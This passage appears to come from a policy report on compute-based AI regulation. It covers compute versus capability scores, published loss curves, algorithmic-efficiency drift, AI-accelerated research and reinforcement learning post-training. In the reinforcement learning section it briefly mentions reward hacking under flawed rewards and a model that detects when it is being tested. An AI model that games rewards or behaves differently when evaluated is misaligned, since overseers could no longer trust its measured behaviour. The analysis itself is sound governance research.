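A regulator could compare compute directly with capability, without using loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes this possible for open models, whose developers often publish parameter and token counts. Epoch AI has much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones. In the table below, the compute figures are calculated from the developers' published numbers using C = 6ND, and the scores come from Epoch AI.

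| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 111.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 125.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.5 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |

The first five models were trained with nearly the same amount of compute, but their scores span 29 points, about two years of progress at the recent rate. Llama 3.1 405B used about ten times as much compute and scored in the middle of that range. Much of the spread reflects release dates, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. But models released at about the same time also differ. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, raising its score to 137.1. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released less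 than two weeks later, used slightly more compute and scored 6.6 points lower. Neither was a reasoning model, and the 90% intervals around their scores do not overlap.

Within a family, the relationship is much more regular. Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, therefore took ten times as much compute as the smallest, with 7 billion, and it scored 15 points higher. From Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 405B, compute rose about 53-fold and the score rose by nearly 14 points, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. There are still exceptions, such as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored a point below the 13-billion one, though that difference is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

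*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, makes the best-known case against relying on compute. Hooker then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, whose *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the argument. Part of the argument is that better data, fine-tuning, the use of tools and new network designs can all improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon-180B. Cohere compares the two by number of parameters, which exaggerates the gap in compute. Falcon-180B has more than twenty times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took only about five times as much compute to train, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text.

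The other part is that two equally capable models can pose different risks, depending on their training data, their safeguards and where people use them. A compute threshold could therefore subject harmless models to scrutiny and miss more dangerous ones. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with medical thresholds for low birth weight, where doctors have good evidence that the measurement is directly related to harm. Cohere develops models and has an interest in how governments regulate them, but the examples of small models beating larger ones are easy to check.

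Defenders of thresholds can accept these examples and still think compute is useful, because its correlation with capability can be strong over a wide range of compute and weak over a narrow one. In March 2023, Cerebras released a 13-billion-parameter model trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and OpenAI released GPT-4, which outsiders estimate took about a thousand times as much. Their ECI scores were 82 and 126. A compute threshold anywhere between the two would have separated a weak model from the strongest in the world. That may be enough for a rule that selects models for testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises legislators to be ready to replace both the number and the measure itself.

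This defence does not extend to early warning, because officials trying to anticipate a jump compare the largest runs with one another. These runs typically differ in compute by a factor of two or five, not a thousand. Within that range, differences in developers' methods affect capability as much as differences in compute do.

### The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Until November 2026, outsiders could study the relationship between loss and capability mainly in open models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He released Anthropic's loss curve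 and discussed Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Under this proposal, each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Many of the numbers appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, this version includes many unpublished tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration, but tested OpenAI's models only in the form available to the public.

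| Model | Loss on the company's own scale | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

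Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean that its models predict text better, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss differently. OpenAI measures it on code from its internal codebase. Its staff, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, value this code as a test because it isn't publicly available, so a model can't have memorised it. Some kinds of text are more predictable than others, and the way a company divides text into tokens also affects loss, because longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that such differences make loss hard to regulate across companies, and suggests looking first at how it changes within each company's models.

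Changes in OpenAI's pretraining loss over time fit poorly with the growth in its models' capability. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Between those two models, the ECI score rose from 126 to 153. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, while the loss was flat. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI.

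Part of the recent fall could be an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test code is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. Newer models may also do better on code in particular because they saw more of it in training. Evidence from open models suggests this matters little. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 models on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, and got much the same results with each.

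The 19 models in Ivanov's study were all reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace did not require any improvement in loss. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed models, but it suggests that loss is informative and that an official who knew only the loss would miss roughly half the progress.

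Pachocki sees loss as a possible early warning because companies can measure it before reinforcement learning and before anyone has tested the model for a new ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that we should expect further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's latest internal model was already at 0.732 in November, and at the 2026 rate, another model would reach 0.70 in two to three months. But the forecast does not specify the abilities, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that nobody had predicted which ones would appear at which loss.

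Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, the first being that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but their capability scores differed by more than 15 points. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, even though o3 had the higher capability score.

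The second drawback is that developers could make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. For example, they could change how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train the model towards an additional goal. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss but could be as capable as any other.

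Kaplan's third concern is that companies facing a limit on pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, its four latest models' scores ranged from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

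For a government that only wants a warning, the most serious of these problems is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Companies have little reason to disguise their loss or change their training methods if reporting it has no consequences, but they would have a reason if a low figure triggered burdensome duties.

Both published curves plot loss against time, so they do not help officials convert a FLOP figure into a loss. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training compute instead. According to 机器之心, Kaplan believes that algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a far worse guide to capability than loss is.

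### What an official could infer from the FLOP figure

A company might notify a government that it is about to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If officials know that the company's last model took a tenth as much, they can reasonably expect the new one to have a slightly lower loss. If the company has kept its methods the same and the Llama models are a fair guide, they can also expect its ECI score to rise by between 8 and 15 points. If they know nothing about the company's earlier models, the compute figure is much less useful for predicting capability, because models trained with equal compute can differ in score by more than that.

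The ECI trend already reflects the usual growth in compute, so a capability jump would take more than that. In November 2026, a model had to score about 6 points above the trend line to count as a jump. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points, the training run would have to be about six times larger than the trend in compute implies. If it adds 15 points, the run would have to be about two and a half times larger. These rough estimates, from models released in 2023 and 2024, suggest that officials should pay attention when a run is several times larger than they expected.

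Even if a run were exceptionally large, officials could not tell from its size which abilities to prepare for. A model might gain 10 ECI points mainly by improving at mathematics or mainly by improving at programming. To forecast performance on particular programming problems, OpenAI needed results from smaller models trained in the same way. A company could include such results in a notice, but officials cannot work them out from the FLOP figure.

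## Better algorithms and the fixed threshold

Companies keep finding training methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a FLOP figure is most informative when a company trains its next model in the same way as its last one. A capability that required a reportable training run one year may need only a run below the threshold a few years later. This casts doubt on the second premise of compute notices, that a jump in capability needs a run above the threshold.

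### How models come to need less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs a third as much compute as an old one to reach the same level, it has a "compute-equivalent gain" of three, in the terms of Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Effective compute combines such gains with the operations themselves:

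Effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

METR (2025) defines growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the older model to match the newer one without any innovations. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as those available at the reference date. Its effective compute is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP counts only the 4 × 10^25 and requires no notice.

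Some of the gains come from the network's architecture, or design. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it. In the transformer, introduced that year, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that this change improved performance as much as using 7.2 times the compute would have (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). They also calculated that dividing the compute budget better between parameters and text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, cut the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four.

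Developers can also improve the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes in its parameters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested optimisers and several details of the network on small transformers. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. All the improvements since the LSTM together gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

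Better training text may matter more than either. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection trained a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

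Some innovations shorten a training run without reducing its FLOP count, so they do not help a company stay below a threshold. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up training by making better use of a chip's memory.

### How fast efficiency improves

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the standard historical estimate. They collected the losses of about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text, Penn Treebank. They then took DeepMind's formula for loss and let each parameter and each token become more effective every year:

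Effective parameters = N × e^(at)

Effective tokens = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are rates the researchers fitted to the data. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The researchers estimated that it doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), so the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

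At roughly this rate, the total gain over nine years would be about 22,000-fold. The researchers advise caution with that number because no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Developers tended to adopt better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date.

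*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured capability with an earlier version of the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of loss. It assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Methods stay the same within a family such as Llama 2, so k can be estimated from the differences between its models. Across three Llama families, k averaged 0.168. For the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of family, since Llama 2 alone gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range was 1 to 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measured capability by the length of task that models can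 complete and estimated a yearly factor of about 3.5.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest recent estimate. For each of several benchmark scores, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any model before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Such lines often rest on very few models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

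That essay, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, when all training compute is counted, including post-training. None of the studies measures post-training well, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models trained with methods and text from 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
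| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to the compute of 2023 | 2.1 | Depends on a long extrapolation |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Losses of models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of task that models complete | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability scores | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from earlier studies | 10 | 2 to 50 |
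| MIRI | Least compute to reach a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | Author expects 20 (2 to 200) for the following year |

The falling price of using AI is a separate matter from the compute needed to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and part from models that need less computation to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating savings in running models as savings in training them. Qwen3-8B, for example, is far cheaper to run than GPT-3 but took more compute to train.

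### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. But when they compared the transformer with a version lacking most of the improvements developers have made since 2017, the ratio hardly changed with scale.

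They then extended these trends to 2023, when a typical notable model took about 10^22 FLOP. The total gain since the LSTM was 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better division of compute between parameters and text accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since the largest experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of 10^22 FLOP. The experiments also did not cover better data or anything developers introduced after 2023.

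If the finding is right, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from larger compute budgets, because each increase in compute widens the transformer's lead over the LSTM even when there are no new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers.

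### How far a fixed threshold drifts

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / r^t FLOP after t years. The table uses a low, a middle and a high rate from the studies above, plus Epoch AI's best guess.

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
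| 1.57 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At a threefold annual rate, a little over two years after a model had just crossed the American threshold, a company could reproduce it while staying below the European one. At the lowest rate, this would take five years. If the 60-fold rate continued for three years, a single A100 chip running at top speed could train the model in about two and a half weeks, which is absurd. That rate is better understood as describing how quickly some developers caught up between 2023 and 2025.

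The historical rates may also exaggerate the drift, because they include the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2025 already used a transformer, so only improvements on 2025 methods can reduce the compute needed to reproduce it. Estimates from recent models are therefore more relevant to the threshold, though less precise.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) counts efficiency gains among the main threats to rules based on compute. It also notes that the AI Act allows its threshold to be changed but contains no formula for doing so. Whether to raise or lower the threshold would not be obvious either, because falling compute needs are a reason to lower it and growth in the largest runs is a reason to raise it.

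### Why the largest developers may stay above the line

The main reply to the drift argument is that big companies use better algorithms too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). A company with a large budget therefore tends to reach new capabilities first, and others reach them later with smaller runs.

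Suppose a leading company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller rival uses 10^25. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for frontier language models since 2020. If the rival still uses 10^25 FLOP after two years, its effective compute is 9 × 10^25, close to the leader's starting point. By then the leader uses 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, with an effective compute of about 2.3 × 10^28, so its advantage has grown from 10-fold to 250-fold.

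In this example the rival's model is not a capability jump, because the leader's models passed that level two years earlier. A fixed threshold would have caught the first appearance of a dangerous ability but missed its spread. Both matter to a government, but only the first appearance counts towards the hit rate. The government could treat the leader's notice as the rough start of a countdown to when developers below the threshold will have the same ability.

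The reply is strongest if large developers know the best methods, keep increasing their training compute and continue to gain from it. It is stronger still if the gains from new algorithms grow with scale, since the biggest runs then benefit most. It fails if a small company discovers a much better method and keeps it secret, and it weakens if the leading developers stop making their runs larger. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of one such case, in which OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

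Pilz and colleagues also point out that once performance on a task approaches its maximum, more compute adds little and smaller developers catch up. If a dangerous task has a low ceiling, the first model to master it may still come from a large training run, but unreported models may be able to do it soon afterwards.

### A sudden advance

When algorithms improve gradually, officials have time to notice that small models are getting better and to change the rule. They have much less time when an advance is sudden. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain equaled nearly two years of progress at the historical rate. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues expect progress to remain uneven, with long periods of small refinements between rare large changes.

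Judging by the Llama models, a training run would have to be about 2.5 to 6 times larger than the trend implies to produce a jump through size alone. An unexpected improvement in efficiency by the same factor would also produce a jump in a run of the usual size.

A company below the threshold would need a larger gain. If the leaders were using 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a run just under 10^26 would use about a fifth as much compute, so the company's methods would have to be 13 to 28 times as efficient as everyone else's to produce a jump. A year later, with the leaders at 2.5 × 10^27, they would have to be 63 to 140 times as efficient. These estimates depend on the Llama models being a fair guide and on the new method working equally well at both scales, but the rising requirement makes an unreported jump from a small developer less likely as the largest runs grow.

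More likely, a company already training far above the threshold would find a better method. It would send a notice, and premise 2 would hold. Officials would record a hit, but the notice would report a similar amount of compute to the company's previous one, so they would have no reason to expect anything unusual.

Notices are unlikely to alert officials to the new method while researchers are still developing it, because much of this work takes little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, the much smaller predecessor of GPT-3. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.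 Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, draw the same distinction between innovations that help mainly in large runs and those that help at any scale.

These findings are compatible, because someone may invent a method with little compute but need a large run to discover how good it is. Gundlach and colleagues make this point about methods that look modest in small experiments. In that case, the result might surprise even the company, which could not have predicted it in a candid notice before the run.

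Benchmark results would show a lasting change in the pace of progress, but only after it had begun. Ho, Denain and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of progress and found that their method could usually detect it within two to three months. The method also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations in which the speed had not changed.

### AI systems that do algorithm research

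Efficiency could also improve faster as AI systems do more of the research. Each new model would help find better training methods, which would make the next model more capable without using more compute. If this feedback were strong enough, capabilities could rise very quickly while the compute figures in companies' notices followed their usual trend.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's researchers reviewed data on models, compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute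 does not explain the change.

METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

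The numbers are less certain than they look. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give an acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear answers that a computer can check. Anthropic also redacted much of the most informative evidence, including that on compute, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for compute notices.

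Even so, the possible effect on a fixed threshold is large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Epoch AI data to estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 ECI points. If Anthropic's index rises with compute at the same rate, the extra 14 points a year are equivalent to an additional ninefold yearly increase in effective compute. This is only a rough estimate because the two indexes use different tests.

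Experiments with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, give a mixed picture of what they can discover:

- *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that designed 105 new network architectures of one efficient type. The best improved on a standard design by nearly three times as much as recent human work had. The system also found a better way to select pretraining text, which raised average benchmark scores by about 4 points.
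- In *A-Train* (2026), a coding agent rewrote training programs to run between 3.8 and 14 times as fast as well-tuned versions. Some of this came from using the chips better, which does not reduce the FLOP count.
- In *Athanor* (2026), four agents took 104 hours to post-train a small model to the level of its developer's own version. They did so mainly by recombining known methods.
- *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) asked agents to improve existing training algorithms. Every system scored in the lowest fifth of the scale, and more than half of the submissions left the learning procedure untouched.
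- *MLS-Bench* (2026) gave agents a limited compute budget for pretraining experiments. They chose uninformative experiments and often did worse when they had more freedom.

The two discouraging benchmarks date from May and August 2026, before that autumn's strongest models came out. They also tested agents working alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers can choose the questions and leave the coding and routine experiments to AI. So agents may speed up research considerably before they can direct it.

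Whether the feedback will grow stronger depends partly on how much the discovery of better algorithms requires larger runs. By the usual test, explained in Epoch AI's February essay, progress can keep accelerating without more compute if doubling all the research effort so far more than doubles algorithmic efficiency. Published estimates of that gain range from less than double to more than double. They may be too low, because they assume that efficiency has improved only threefold a year, or too high, because they count gains from scaling up the transformer as the result of research. The essay describes a runaway acceleration as possible but less likely than not. Lifland and colleagues, writing after METR's investigation, expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

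Compute notices would be a poor way to follow this process. Agents can test thousands of ideas in runs far below any threshold, and the company reports only the large run that uses the results. If the acceleration at Anthropic continues, officials could receive notices at about the expected times, for runs of about the expected size, while the models improved twice as fast as before.

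## Reinforcement learning, distillation and what the compute count includes

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the compute used to train a language model when the European Union drafted the AI Act. At the time, a company that reported only its pretraining compute left out very little. Companies have since learned to get large gains from using compute in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, generating training data with other models, and training small models to imitate large ones. The third premise of compute notices is that the reported figure covers the compute that produced the capability. Whether this holds now depends on which of these uses a rule counts.

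### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its method in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for this model. Pretraining therefore took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold.

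DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The first result was an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It practised on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. A program scored each attempt by comparing the answer with the correct one or by running the code on test cases. It also rewarded attempts that kept the reasoning separate from the answer.
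3. The program subtracted the average score of the 16 attempts from each score and divided the result by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores varied.
4. Training changed the parameters to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

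DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but its attempts grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens as it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the rise came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

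R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning again. It then fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions that an intermediate version had written. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

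| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

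DeepSeek-V3 in the first column is the ordinary assistant that the company made from the same base model. It had already learned from an R1-series model, so the table probably understates the effect of reinforcement learning. The gains are largest in mathematics and contest programming. Scores for knowledge and software repair barely changed. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software repair because the tests take a long time to run.

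### What the reinforcement learning cost

Pretraining the base model took 2,664,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took another 101,000 chip-hours, or 3.8% of the pretraining figure. All the training for R1 after pretraining, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5%. These figures leave out trial runs, including DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a smaller model.

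The share of FLOP was probably lower still. In a study of companies' research spending, Epoch AI gives the H800's top speed as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and assumes that chips reach only 5 to 20% of it during reinforcement learning, because generating text uses them inefficiently. On those assumptions, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours amount to between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.5 to 2% of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's essay on compute-based policies puts the share at one-fifth, but DeepSeek's chip-hours don't support that, because the share would have been only 11% even if the chips had run at top speed throughout.

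A notice covering both stages would have given a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with or without the reinforcement learning. Even if the rule had counted every operation correctly, the total would have given officials no sign that the model had become much better at mathematics.

### How much leading developers spend on it

American companies publish much less, so outsiders rely on estimates. Epoch AI thinks the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, its probable base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

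In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace could not last, because if reinforcement learning started at 5% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would overtake pretraining in about seven months. After that, it could grow only about as fast as a company's total training budget, unless the company cut back on pretraining.

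The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of progress. Epoch AI calls the link between GPT-4o and o1 a best guess. The claim fits OpenAI's pretraining loss, which hardly moved over that period. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift across the industry, where pretraining grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4 before companies turned to reinforcement learning on models they had already pretrained. But OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, so pretraining has become important again, at least at OpenAI.

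In 2026, Cursor, a smaller developer that makes coding software, published a compute figure for its Composer 2.5 model, which it built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's product page, *Composer*, 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's own additional training. Cursor does not separate that figure into further pretraining and reinforcement learning. Its previous model, Composer 2, built on the same base, scored 73.7% on a multilingual test of software repair. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8%, close to the 80.5% of Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

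### Gains per operation

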